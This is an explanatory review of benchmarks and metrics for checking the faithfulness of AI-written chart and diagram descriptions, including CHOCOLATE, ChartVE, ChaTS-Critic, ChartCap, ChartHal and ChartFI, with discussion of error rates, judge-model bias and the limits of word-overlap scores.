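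### Six systems and two chart collections

The study tested six systems from 2023:

- ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart, small models trained specifically on charts;
- DePlot with GPT-4, in which DePlot turns the chart into a table and GPT-4 writes a caption from the table;
- GPT-4V and Bard, general-purpose vision-language models from OpenAI and Google.

Each system captioned 100 fairly simple charts from the VisText collection and 100 charts from Pew that are more complex but often have the values printed on them. After removing empty and other invalid outputs, the team had 1,187 captions with 5,323 sentences.

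Seven crowd workers who had passed qualification tests marked the errors. Their agreement on whether a sentence was consistent with its chart was substantial but imperfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.63. Agreement with the majority was 91%, but this figure is less informative than kappa because at least half of the votes on a yes-or-no question always match the majority.

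### Sentences or captions?

The annotators found an error in 2,762 of the 5,323 sentences (52%). Of the 1,187 captions, 974 (82%) counted as wrong because they had at least one sentence with an error.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between systems. The table shows how often each system's sentences and captions contained an error.

| System | Sentences per VisText caption | VisText sentences | VisText captions | Pew sentences | Pew captions |
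|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartT5 | 2.7 | 74% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| MatCha | 1.7 | 61% | 67% | 83% | 98% |
| UniChart | 1.6 | 43% | 48% | 79% | 97% |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | 4.6 | 51% | 90% | 45% | 83% |
| Bard | 8.6 | 70% | 99% | 43% | 94% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7 | 37% | 83% | 18% | 50% |

On VisText, GPT-4V made errors in a smaller share of its sentences than UniChart did, but far more of its captions contained an error because they were more than three times as long. A reader who wants an entirely correct caption would therefore do better with UniChart, though one who wants a lot of information would probably prefer GPT-4V. The study did not measure omissions, so it can't show how much more information GPT-4V's captions convey.

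Huang and colleagues also report that 81% of the captions from GPT-4V and Bard combined contained an error. Across both collections, the error rate was 96% for Bard and 67% for GPT-4V.

The two overall rates, 52% and 82%, also show that errors cluster. The average caption had about 4.5 sentences. If every sentence had an independent 52% chance of being wrong, the share of captions with at least one error would be:

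1 − 0.48^4.5 ≈ 0.96

That would leave about 45 captions without errors, but the annotators found 213. Part of the gap arises because some systems are much more accurate than others. Repeating the calculation separately for each system and collection gives about 100 error-free captions. The rest of the gap is probably because some charts are harder to read than others and each system's captions vary in length.

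Counting errors by sentence is imprecise, since a sentence with three wrong numbers counts the same as a sentence with one. The frequency of each error type also depends on what the captions discuss. Magnitude errors were rare mainly because captions seldom mentioned the size of a change. To correct for this, the team took 30 captions per system from each collection and counted only the sentences that mentioned a value, label, trend or magnitude. For GPT-4V, 40% of the VisText sentences that mentioned a value got one wrong, compared with 8% of the Pew sentences. GPT-4V probably did worse on VisText because it often had to estimate values from the axes, whereas it could copy printed numbers from the Pew charts. In an example that plotted the same data with and without printed values, its caption was more accurate when the values were printed.

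### How ChartVE scores a caption

CHOCOLATE has no reference captions, so Huang and colleagues built ChartVE (chart visual entailment), a metric that needs only the chart and the caption. A chart "entails" a sentence if the sentence follows from what the chart shows. To train a model to recognise entailment, they generated many true and false sentences about charts from existing datasets.

The true sentences came from two sources. The team converted questions and answers about charts into statements, and it split existing captions into sentences. A program then made false sentences by altering the true ones. Suppose a bar chart shows that bus route 14 carried 40,000 passengers in 2022, 50,000 in 2023 and 60,000 in 2024:

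| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | How many passengers did the route carry in 2023? 50,000. |
| True statement | The route carried 50,000 passengers in 2023. |
| Value swapped with another from the table | The route carried 60,000 passengers in 2023. |
| Label swapped with another from the table | The route carried 50,000 passengers in 2024. |
| Trend word reversed in another true statement | Passenger numbers decreased from 2022 to 2024. |
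| Sentence from another chart | Umbrella sales peaked in November. |

This produced about 595,000 examples. The team used most of them to fine-tune UniChart to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the image entails a sentence. The score for a sentence depends on the raw scores, l, that the model gives to the two answers:

sentence score = e^(l_yes) ÷ (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no))

A caption's score is the lowest of its sentence scores. If its three sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the caption scores 0.2.

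The training examples have two likely weaknesses. The false numbers always come from the chart's table, so the model is never trained on a near miss such as 53,000 instead of 50,000, the kind of error that misreading an axis produces. Some of the "true" sentences may also be unsupported. One source was Chart-to-Text, a collection of charts with captions from the web. In *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi* (Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues, 2024), people checked captions for 60 of these charts and found that about 40% of the sentences did not follow from the chart.

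### Why ChartVE takes the minimum

Taking the minimum sentence score matches how CHOCOLATE labels captions, because one wrong sentence makes the whole caption wrong. People don't seem to apply this rule when they give a single verdict on a longer text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models separately judge each sentence in four collections of text summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with the average of the sentence judgments than with the minimum.

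Errors by the language models could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm changes the minimum much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, from summaries that people had accepted, and found that the models were right about 61 of them.

CHOCOLATE avoids most of this problem because its annotators judged each sentence separately, and the team derived the caption labels from those judgments. But Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency within sentences. If CHOCOLATE's annotators also accepted some sentences that were only mostly right, the true error rate was higher than 52%.

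### Agreement with human judgment

Huang and colleagues compared ChartVE with other ways to score captions. Two of these, SummaC and QAFactEval, use only text and compare the caption with a reference from the original collection. The others are AI systems the team asked to judge each caption. The table gives each method's Kendall's tau with the human labels.

| Scorer | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by DePlot with GPT-4 | Captions by the three chart models |
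|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (text only) | −0.011 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| QAFactEval (text only) | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Bard | −0.014 | 0.105 | 0.291 |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4V | 0.157 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| ChartVE | 0.178 | 0.091 | 0.215 |

All of these correlations are weak. The highest for captions by GPT-4V and Bard, the strongest captioning models of the time, was 0.178. The chart models' captions contained more obvious mistakes, such as nonsense and statements about other subjects, so their errors were easier to detect. The text-only metrics were nearly useless because a reference caption mentions only a few of the facts in a chart.

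The study also measures how often a model scores a correct caption higher than an incorrect one, which is easier to interpret than tau. On captions written by GPT-4V or Bard, ChartVE did this about 65% of the time and GPT-4V 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChartVE's advantage on these captions is tiny, though it is a much smaller model than GPT-4V.

No scorer was best on all three groups, and the study recommends a different one for each. This advice is of little help to a developer with a new captioning model, who can't know which group the model's errors will resemble.

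GPT-4V also favoured its own corrections when used as a judge. The researchers tested several systems for correcting the faulty captions, including one of their own, C2TFEC, which converts the chart into a table and has GPT-4 use the table to fix the caption. For captions originally written by GPT-4V and Bard, GPT-4V accepted 61% of its own corrections and 36% of C2TFEC's. People who checked a sample found fewer errors in C2TFEC's corrections.

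### A picture of 2023

CHOCOLATE measured the error rates of models that are now obsolete. The team collected Bard's captions in October 2023, before Google replaced Bard's underlying model with Gemini. High error rates were normal then. *VisText* (2023), which introduced one of the two chart collections, found that about half of the statements about statistics and trends in its own model's captions were accurate.

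Models have since become much better at reading charts. Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, tested models on 107 chart questions that GPT-4V had failed. This selection makes GPT-4V look worse than it was, so it is fairer to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which scored about 20 to 40 percentage points lower. The study tested question answering rather than captioning. *ChartFI* (2026) measures errors in descriptions by newer models, and *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) scores descriptions of scientific figures and tests how well models resist bias from altered captions.

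CHOCOLATE's error types have remained more useful than its error rates, although later studies divide errors differently. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) applied error categories from text generation to summaries by GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude 3, and found that wrong entities were the most common error. *ChartInsighter* (2025) labels types of hallucination sentence by sentence in summaries of time-series charts.

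### ChaTS-Critic: checking against an extracted table

ChartVE judges a sentence directly from the image. ChaTS-Critic, the metric that Krichene and colleagues proposed in 2024, first recovers the numbers:

1. DePlot converts the chart into a table.
2. A language model, PaLM 2, decides eight times whether the table supports a sentence. The sentence's score is the share of "yes" decisions.
3. The score for the summary is the share of its sentences that score above a threshold of 0.75.

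The team had people rate the sentences in four sets of summaries for 60 charts. For whole summaries, ChaTS-Critic's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.41 to 0.62 across the four sets. The correlation for BLEURT, a metric trained to compare a text with a reference, ranged from 0.17 to 0.46, and BLEU's was at most 0.34. These are Pearson correlations on different captions, so they aren't directly comparable with ChartVE's results.

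The published accuracy figures also reveal how many errors ChaTS-Critic missed. The table covers three of the four sets:

| Summaries | Unsupported sentences | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions from the web | 40% | 67% | 92% |
| PaLM 2 | 25% | 52% | 91% |
| PaLM 2, best of ten according to ChaTS-Critic | 11% | 34% | 99% |

Using ChaTS-Critic to choose the best of ten summaries more than halved the share of unsupported sentences. It detected only a third of the errors that remained, because the selection had already removed many of those it could detect. A developer who selects captions with a metric should therefore use a different method to measure the result.

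Selection also made the summaries less informative. The share of sentences that raters considered relevant fell from 69% to 59%, because ChaTS-Critic tends to favour simple sentences over those that combine several statistics.

The method depends on the extracted table. Krichene and colleagues found that replacing DePlot's tables with the original data changed F1 by less than one point, but DePlot had trained on similar charts. In the CHOCOLATE study, DePlot scored only 16 out of 100 at extracting tables from VisText charts, and further training on VisText raised this to 78.

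Current vision-language models could replace DePlot. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) compared DePlot with nine of these models on 300 charts, counting an extracted number as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. The nine models had F1 scores of 79.1% to 96.0%, and DePlot scored 74.3%. Much of the difference came from box plots, on which DePlot scored 24.8%. On charts from a collection it had trained on, DePlot did better than four of the six models tested.

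Carstensen's scoring does not account for which series or group a number belongs to. A table with every number right but two columns swapped would get a perfect score, yet a metric that relied on that table would accept label errors and reject correct sentences.

### ChartCap: redrawing the chart from its caption

If a caption describes a chart accurately and in enough detail, someone should be able to redraw the chart from it. Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025), in *ChartCap*, based their Visual Consistency Score on this idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives only the caption and writes a program to draw the chart. If the program fails, Claude receives the error message and tries again. An image model then converts the original and redrawn charts into vectors, and the score is the cosine between them.

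Unlike ChartVE and ChaTS-Critic, this score can fall because a caption leaves something out. A caption that says only that prices increased will probably produce a straight line, even if the line in the original chart rises, dips and recovers.

To test the metric, the team had people compare pairs of captions. The table shows how often each metric gave the higher score to the caption people preferred. BERTScore rates a caption by how similar the vectors for its words are to those for the words in a reference.

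| Metric | More informative | More accurate | Fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 60.5% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| BERTScore | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| METEOR | 70.3% | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| Visual Consistency Score | 79.3% | 77.0% | 77.3% |

The new metric agreed with people most often on all three questions, but it is less sensitive to wrong numbers. When Lim and colleagues corrected errors by hand, the score rose by 6.1% for fixing an invented axis and 4.7% for adding a missing data series, but only 1.3% for correcting a wrong maximum or minimum. A redrawn chart with one bar at the wrong height still looks much like the original, but the peak value may be the most important fact in the caption for an analyst.

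In 4 of 100 programs written from vague captions, the redrawing model also invented data that the caption had not given.

Redrawing also speeds up human checking. Lim and colleagues used it to verify captions for their dataset of 565,000 charts. A person took about 6 seconds to compare the original chart with the redrawn one, and 145 seconds to check the caption itself. In a test on 100 captions, the quicker check accepted no incorrect captions and rejected 10% of the correct ones. A small model trained on the dataset wrote captions that people judged more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the raters agreed only slightly about which of those captions had fewer hallucinations (chance-corrected agreement of 0.27).

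### ChartHal: questions that the chart can't answer

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ChartHal*, tested whether models invent answers to questions about charts. Their benchmark has 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers, divided by how the question relates to the chart:

- irrelevant: the question is about another subject;
- missing: the subject fits, but the chart lacks the requested detail;
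- contradictory: the question rests on a false statement about the chart;
- normal: the chart provides what the question asks for.

A contradictory question about the voter chart might be "Since turnout rose from 1986 to 2014, which group gained the most?" A model gets credit if it points out the false premise. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Irrelevant | Missing | Contradictory | Normal | Overall |
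|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1% | 69.8% | 19.0% | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 52.6% | 49.5% | 58.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 20.8% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 70.7% | 34.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 13.8% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 41.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5 did best of these four on normal questions, but it scored only 34.5% overall because it usually tried to answer the others too. The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions, 77% of which have no valid answer. A program that always replied "The chart does not contain this information" would probably get the irrelevant and missing questions right, which alone would give it 58%, more than any model in the study.

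Wang and colleagues deliberately left out of the prompts any mention that a question might be unanswerable, because people rarely say so in practice. On a small set of unanswerable questions from another benchmark, adding such an instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 1.4% to 76.0%. The low scores therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer even when the model can detect that information is missing.

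ChartHal does not measure how often captions are wrong. A request to describe a chart contains no false premise, and a model that accepts a false premise in a question might still describe the same chart correctly. The benchmark is more relevant when someone reads a caption and then asks a follow-up question. If the caption contains an error, such as a false claim that turnout rose, the reader may repeat it in the question, and ChartHal's results suggest that many models would answer without correcting it.

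## Long descriptions of scientific charts: ChartFI

Most CHOCOLATE captions were a few sentences long. Scientific charts often have several panels, and current models can write hundreds of words about a single chart. *ChartFI*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests the accuracy and content of such long descriptions. The paper also compares four ways to check them for errors. Two of these, asking a judge model and checking claims against an extracted table, were the main approaches in earlier chart studies.

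### Four levels of chart description

*ChartFI* classifies the content of descriptions using a scheme from *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* by Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021). They collected 582 descriptions of 50 charts and sorted the 2,147 sentences into four levels. The examples below, adapted from theirs, describe a scatter plot of men's and women's life expectancy in high-income and low-income countries.

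| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construction | Chart type, title, axes, colours | The vertical axis shows women's life expectancy, from 40 to 90 years. |
| 2. Statistics | Averages, extremes, comparisons of values | Men in low-income countries live 60 years on average, and women 65. |
| 3. Patterns | Overall trends, clusters, exceptions | The low-income countries are more spread out than the high-income ones. |
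| 4. Context | Causes, events, expert knowledge | People in low-income countries probably die younger partly because they have less access to healthcare. |

The levels differ in how an evaluator can check them. A program can check level 1 statements against the code that drew the chart and level 2 statements against the underlying table. Level 3 requires some judgment, because people may disagree about whether a group of points is "spread out". An evaluator cannot confirm the level 4 example from the scatter plot, which contains no data on healthcare. A strict evaluator would therefore count that sentence as a hallucination, even though it is plausible.

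Lundgard and Satyanarayan then asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people to rank the four levels by usefulness for 15 charts. Blind readers generally ranked levels 2 and 3 highest, while sighted readers preferred levels 3 and 4. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers said that descriptions should leave out the writer's interpretation and context. One wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading someone else's analysis. Both groups usually ranked level 1 last, but blind readers ranked it first in 101 of 450 cases. Some said it is useful alongside other levels but almost useless alone.

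### How ChartFI built its references

The *ChartFI* team started with 53,660 candidate charts from scientific papers and kept 1,530 after filtering them for complexity and reviewing them by hand. It then produced a reference description in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 described the chart from the image alone, covering levels 1 to 3.
2. Gemini 3 Pro revised the description using passages from the paper that discussed the chart. This added level 4 content and shifted the emphasis to the most important findings.
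3. Three members of the team checked every claim against the chart and the paper, corrected errors such as invented values, and deleted claims that they could not verify.

The second step produced 992 descriptions, and 896 remained after the checks. They average 241 words, and 608 of them describe images with more than one chart. Filtering the charts and checking the descriptions took about 182 hours. That is at most 11 minutes per description, each of which contains about 20 separate points.

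Based on the published counts, about 8% of these points are level 1, 46% level 2, 31% level 3 and 14% level 4. *ChartFI* puts comparisons and correlations in level 3, whereas Lundgard and Satyanarayan put simple comparisons and correlations in level 2, so the two sets of labels are not fully comparable.

### Four ways to check a description

To choose a method for measuring faithfulness, the team varied both the text being checked and the way of checking it. The text was either the whole description or a list of facts extracted from it. In one way of checking, a judge model compared the text with the chart image. In the other, one model converted the chart into a table and another wrote code to test the text against that table.

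| Text to check | Checker | Steps that can introduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole description | Judge model | Judging the image |
| Extracted facts | Judge model | Extracting facts, judging the image |
| Whole description | Generated code | Reading the table, writing the code |
| Extracted facts | Generated code | Extracting facts, reading the table, writing the code |

The test used 16 descriptions by several models, covering 13 types of chart. Two members of the team labelled 938 points in them as right or wrong. Giving a judge model the whole description worked best, with an F1 of 0.91. The two methods that used a judge model both beat the two that used code, and checking whole descriptions gave higher precision than checking extracted facts.

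**Lost meaning.** Extracting facts can remove the part of a sentence that is wrong. In one case, "significantly increase" became "increases", so the checker had no chance to notice that the increase was small. Suppose a chart shows that a bus route carried 59,000 passengers in 2023 and 60,000 in 2024, and a description says that passenger numbers "increased significantly". *ChartFI* stores each fact in six fields, roughly like this:

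- type: trend;
- parameters: INCREASE;
- measure: number of passengers;
- context: route 14;
- breakdown: year;
- focus: 2023 to 2024.

The stored fact is true, although the original sentence is misleading. This loss comes partly from the format, which restricts trends to directions such as INCREASE, DECREASE and PEAK. Some of the magnitude errors that CHOCOLATE's annotators marked are therefore impossible to detect.

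**Misread charts.** If the model that converts the chart into a table reads a bar as 45 instead of 54, the code will reject a correct claim and may accept a false one. *MM-ReportBench* (2026), which tests AI-written reports based on tables, limits this problem by using the source table whenever its confidence in the data extracted from a chart falls below 0.8. An evaluator who has only an image from a paper has no source table to use.

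Generated code can run without an error message and still test the wrong thing. For example, to check a claim that points cluster in one region, one program tested only whether at least one point fell there. Lim and colleagues describe a similar risk in *ChartCap*, where an accurate caption can fail because the program that redraws the chart is wrong. Such an error does little harm when filtering a dataset, because it only removes a usable caption, but when scoring a captioning model it unfairly lowers the model's score.

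The judge model also made mistakes. It sometimes misunderstood the chart, and a checker could overlook an error that the description plainly contained.

### What the comparison does and does not settle

These results are mainly evidence against extraction that discards qualifiers, so evaluators can still split descriptions into claims. A claim written as an ordinary sentence can keep the word "significantly", and the evaluator still gets a list of individual errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of fact-checking for text, also treats lost context as a major risk of splitting claims. It proposes keeping the smaller parts but scoring the evidence for them against the full original claim.

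The test is also small. Its 938 points come from only 16 descriptions, and a checker that misreads one chart may get many points about it wrong, so the results could change considerably with other charts. The F1 of 0.91 shows that the checker is good at detecting errors only if it was calculated for errors. If it was calculated for correct statements, it is less impressive, because a checker that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.92 when 85% of statements are correct.

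*ChartFI* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to score faithfulness, and a weaker judge model might not outperform generated code. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI-generated chart code, reports that open-source models often choose the wrong chart even when the differences are clear.

### The faithfulness formula

After the comparison, the team adopted the judge model with the whole description. The score is:

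faithfulness = 1 − (errors in the generated description ÷ facts in the reference description)

This is not the same as precision, because the denominator comes from the reference. A model that writes more does not get a larger denominator, but each additional error still lowers its score. Suppose the reference contains 20 facts:

| Description | Claims | Errors | Precision | ChartFI faithfulness |
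|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 2 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Long | 40 | 3 | 92.5% | 0.85 |

The short description gets the higher faithfulness score even though a larger share of its claims is false, because the formula measures the number of errors relative to the number of facts in the reference. This is useful to a reader who cares about the total number of false statements, but a score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the claims are true. A description with more errors than the reference has facts would get a negative score.

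To discourage very short answers, the team asked every model for a paragraph of at least 150 words.

### Results for current models

The paper has two versions, one with five models and one with seven. In the seven-model version, faithfulness ranges from 0.95 for GPT-5.4 to 0.73 for Llama-4-Scout, with coverage scores near 0.3. The table shows the five-model results, along with BLEU and BLEURT, two older metrics that compare a description with the reference. Higher is better for all four metrics.

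| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 0.336 | 0.073 | −0.483 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.947 | 0.315 | 0.072 | −0.434 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.864 | 0.306 | 0.062 | −0.480 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 0.290 | 0.057 | −0.485 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 0.246 | 0.054 | −0.476 |

With about 20 facts per reference, a score of 0.95 corresponds to roughly one detected error per description, which is about how many the best models make. InternVL3.5-14B's 0.813 corresponds to about four, and Llama-4-Scout's 0.73 would correspond to about five. The judge probably misses other errors, and the team acknowledges that existing methods fail to detect many fine-grained hallucinations.

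Models often assigned a colour to the wrong category or misread the height of a bar, and a misread value could lead them to report a false trend or maximum. When a chart contradicted what is typical in its field, models tended to describe the expected result instead. They also tended to describe each panel separately, even when the main finding depended on comparing panels.

### Coverage as an F1 score

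*ChartFI* defines coverage as the share of the reference's facts that a description matches, but reports an F1 score. F1 also depends on precision, the share of the description's facts that match the reference, so including a true fact that the reference leaves out lowers the score.

Suppose the reference contains 10 facts and a model's description contains 20, five of which match. The description covers half of the reference, but only a quarter of its own facts match, so its F1 is 0.33. A score near 0.3 can therefore come from a description that covers much more than 30% of the reference. The reference may also include facts from the paper that aren't in the chart, which a model given only the chart can't be expected to produce.

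A program decides whether two facts match by comparing their fields and adding up the weighted results. The parameters and the measure each have a weight of 0.3, the context has 0.2, and the breakdown and the focus have 0.1 each. A total of at least 0.7 counts as a match. The program accepts different wording for the same idea, such as "has the highest score" and "ranks first".

Under these weights, a fact can match even if its direction is wrong. If passenger numbers rise in the reference but fall in the description, and all the other fields agree, the total is exactly 0.7. The description would get credit for covering the trend, unless another rule excludes the match. The faithfulness score should still record the error, which is a good reason to report both scores.

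### Credit for interpretation

*ChartFI* has two further scores, for informativeness and "acuity". Informativeness depends on the levels of the statements in a description. The base weights are 1 for level 1, 6 for level 2, and 7 for levels 3 and 4, and the program adjusts them to the mix of levels in the reference. The score does not depend on whether a statement is true, so an invented explanation counts as much as a correct one.

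Acuity measures how well a description uses expert knowledge, on a scale of up to 5. All five models scored lowest on explaining why a pattern occurs. GPT-5.4 scored 2.53 on this aspect and at least 3.2 on each of the other four.

These scores reflect an assumption that a description should add to what the reader can already see. That suits a sighted researcher with the chart on the same page, but it suits alt text much less well. A blind reader may need the axes and values first, and most of the blind readers in the 2021 study did not want interpretation. A developer who chose a model for alt text by its informativeness or acuity could end up with one that interprets too much and omits some of the axes and values.

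### Agreement with experts

To test the scores, three people with experience of chart summaries rated 50 descriptions from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities. *ChartFI*'s faithfulness scores agreed with these experts' ratings almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. In the five-model version, the Spearman correlation was 0.83 between the scores and the experts' ratings, and 0.89 between pairs of experts. In the seven-model version, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.86.

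However, the 50 descriptions came from five models of very different ability. A judge could achieve a fairly high correlation with the experts' ratings just by recognising which descriptions came from stronger models, without finding any particular error. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would remove this effect but would require many more ratings. Because the experts rated whole descriptions, their ratings also can't show whether the judge marked the right sentences as false.

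### Ranking models and detecting errors

BLEU ranks the models in the same order as faithfulness does in both versions of the paper. A random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching for five models and a 1 in 5,040 chance for seven. But BLEU doesn't use the chart, and one wrong number barely changes its score for a 240-word description.

BLEU can still rank the models correctly because stronger models tend both to misread fewer charts and to write descriptions that are more like the references. The link between the two can be very weak, since averaging over many charts removes most of the random variation. Gemini 3 Flash's average BLEU score is about 0.011 higher than Qwen3.5-Plus's. Suppose that each model's scores for individual descriptions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that they vary independently:

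| Comparison | Chance that Gemini 3 Flash scores higher |
|---|---|
| One description by each model | About 60% |
| Averages over 896 descriptions by each model | Almost 100% |

A developer could rely on the averages to judge which of the two models is better overall. But for deciding which of two particular descriptions to trust, the scores are only slightly better than chance, and they don't show which sentence is wrong.

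Studies of other kinds of text have found the same gap. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems translating into English but below 0.5 for single segments. The paper suggests that a metric may penalise bad output but be unable to distinguish average output from good. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports this pattern for ROUGE, another word-overlap metric, which gave low scores to bad texts but often to good ones too. Its correlation with human judgment of single texts was only 0.31.

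Averaging removes random variation but not a consistent bias for or against one model. In *CapArena*, METEOR and the rule of preferring longer captions both did fairly well on individual captions but ranked the models poorly. A judge model with reference captions did well at both tasks, but good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other.

BLEURT fails even at ranking, placing the least faithful model second in both versions of the paper. In the five-model version, this is InternVL3.5-14B, but four of the five BLEURT scores lie within 0.009 of each other, so the order of those four models means little. The top two BLEU scores are also nearly equal, and their order could easily have been different on another set of charts. In their review, Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that automatic metrics are poor at measuring improvements from one system to another, which is what a developer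 comparing two similar models needs to measure.

### References and judges from the same families

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, and two models from the same families, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the top two places for faithfulness, coverage and BLEU. These two may be the best models in the test, but their descriptions may also resemble the references in wording and choice of facts, which would raise their BLEU and coverage scores without making the descriptions any better.

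*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of bias in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts, which all three then translated. When an independent metric scored the translations, each model ranked, on average, between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When each model also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The tests used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where a model's output is especially repetitive. The effect may be smaller for English descriptions of charts.

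*ChartFI*'s faithfulness score is less exposed to bias in the references because it uses them only to count facts, and that count is the same for every model that describes a given chart. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a greater risk because it is related to Gemini 3 Flash, and Koyama and colleagues found that judges can overrate captions by related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of text answers with human ratings. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The study did not include Gemini.

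Even if the bias is small, it could affect close comparisons. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias they measured. In *ChartFI*, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3 Flash in faithfulness by 0.003, so a bias of about 0.02 could determine which comes first. It could not explain Gemini 3 Flash's lead of 0.083 over Qwen3.5-Plus. The scales differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

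A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on output from the judge or one of its relatives. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had these larger models judge the results. In most pairings, judges favoured the models trained on their own answers. The bias was weaker when a relative of the judge had written the training data, at 8.9% for a model in the same series and 2.8% for one in a different series of the same family. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so an evaluator may not know which models have this advantage.

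The seven-model version of *ChartFI* adds a check with 43 author-written references. They are a good test of whether the AI-written references favour GPT and Gemini models, although 43 is a small number for separating models with similar scores. They can't reveal bias in the judge, so the team would need to test for that by repeating the faithfulness scoring with a judge from an unrelated model family, or by having people label the errors in a sample of each model's descriptions.

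## Descriptions of diagrams

Readers usually use diagrams to see how things connect, rather than to look up values as they would in a chart. Flowcharts, food webs and computer network diagrams all consist of labelled parts with lines or arrows between them. To describe one faithfully, a model has to name the right parts, copy their labels correctly, say which parts the lines join and give the direction of each arrow. In a flowchart, the arrows also set the order of the steps, so a description can name every step and still get the order wrong.

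### Boxes and arrows: a worked example

Suppose that a flowchart explains a ticket gate at a bus station. It has six boxes and six arrows, none of which carries a label:

- tap card → check balance;
- check balance → open gate;
- check balance → show warning;
- open gate → board bus;
- show warning → top up;
- top up → check balance.

A model writes: "Tap card leads to check balance. Check balance leads to open gate. Check balance leads to show warning. Open gate leads to board bus. Top up leads to show warning." The description names all six boxes, but it reverses the arrow from the warning to the top-up and omits the arrow from the top-up back to the balance check. A passenger would not learn what to do after the warning.

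Four of the five arrows in the description are right, so precision over the arrows is 80%. The flowchart has six arrows, so coverage is 67% (or 83% if an arrow counts as covered when the description addresses it, even wrongly, as in *CapProbe*). Both figures are 100% for the boxes. An evaluator who pools boxes and arrows would find 10 of 11 claims correct, or 91%, which overstates how well the description captures the arrows.

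The reversed arrow barely lowers word-overlap scores. If the reference is a correct six-sentence description in the same style, all 30 words of the faulty description match it, as do 24 of the 25 word pairs within its sentences. BLEU-2 is 0.80, and nearly all of the loss comes from the penalty for being shorter than the reference. Correcting the arrow would raise arrow precision from 80% to 100% but BLEU-2 only to 0.82.

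CLIPScore is unlikely to do better. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) cites evidence that CLIP's vectors may not contain enough information to tell whether an arrow is present or which way it points.

### Parts against relations

Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, asked nine models multiple-choice questions about the parts of diagrams and the relations between them. They used 1,001 real diagrams from sciences such as ecology, astronomy and geology. For each experiment they also generated 1,000 synthetic diagrams, each with two to nine randomly chosen things, such as a cow, and arrows between random pairs. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

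| Question | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: which of these things is in the diagram? | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| Synthetic: which of these pairs does an arrow connect? | 58.9% | 76.6% |
| Synthetic: how many things connect to this one? | 52.6% | 70.2% |
| Real: questions about parts, such as which producer is shown | 82.6% | 93.1% |
| Real: questions about relations, such as which animal eats krill | 68.7% | 84.1% |

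In the synthetic rows, things are shown as text labels, which GPT-4o could read almost perfectly, so illegible labels can't explain its errors about arrows. On the real diagrams, accuracy on relations also fell as the number of parts grew, while accuracy on parts stayed steady. Hou and colleagues' conclusion that models can barely identify relations is too strong, since one model scores 77% where guessing scores 25%. But the gap in accuracy between parts and relations is large, at least for these models from 2024.

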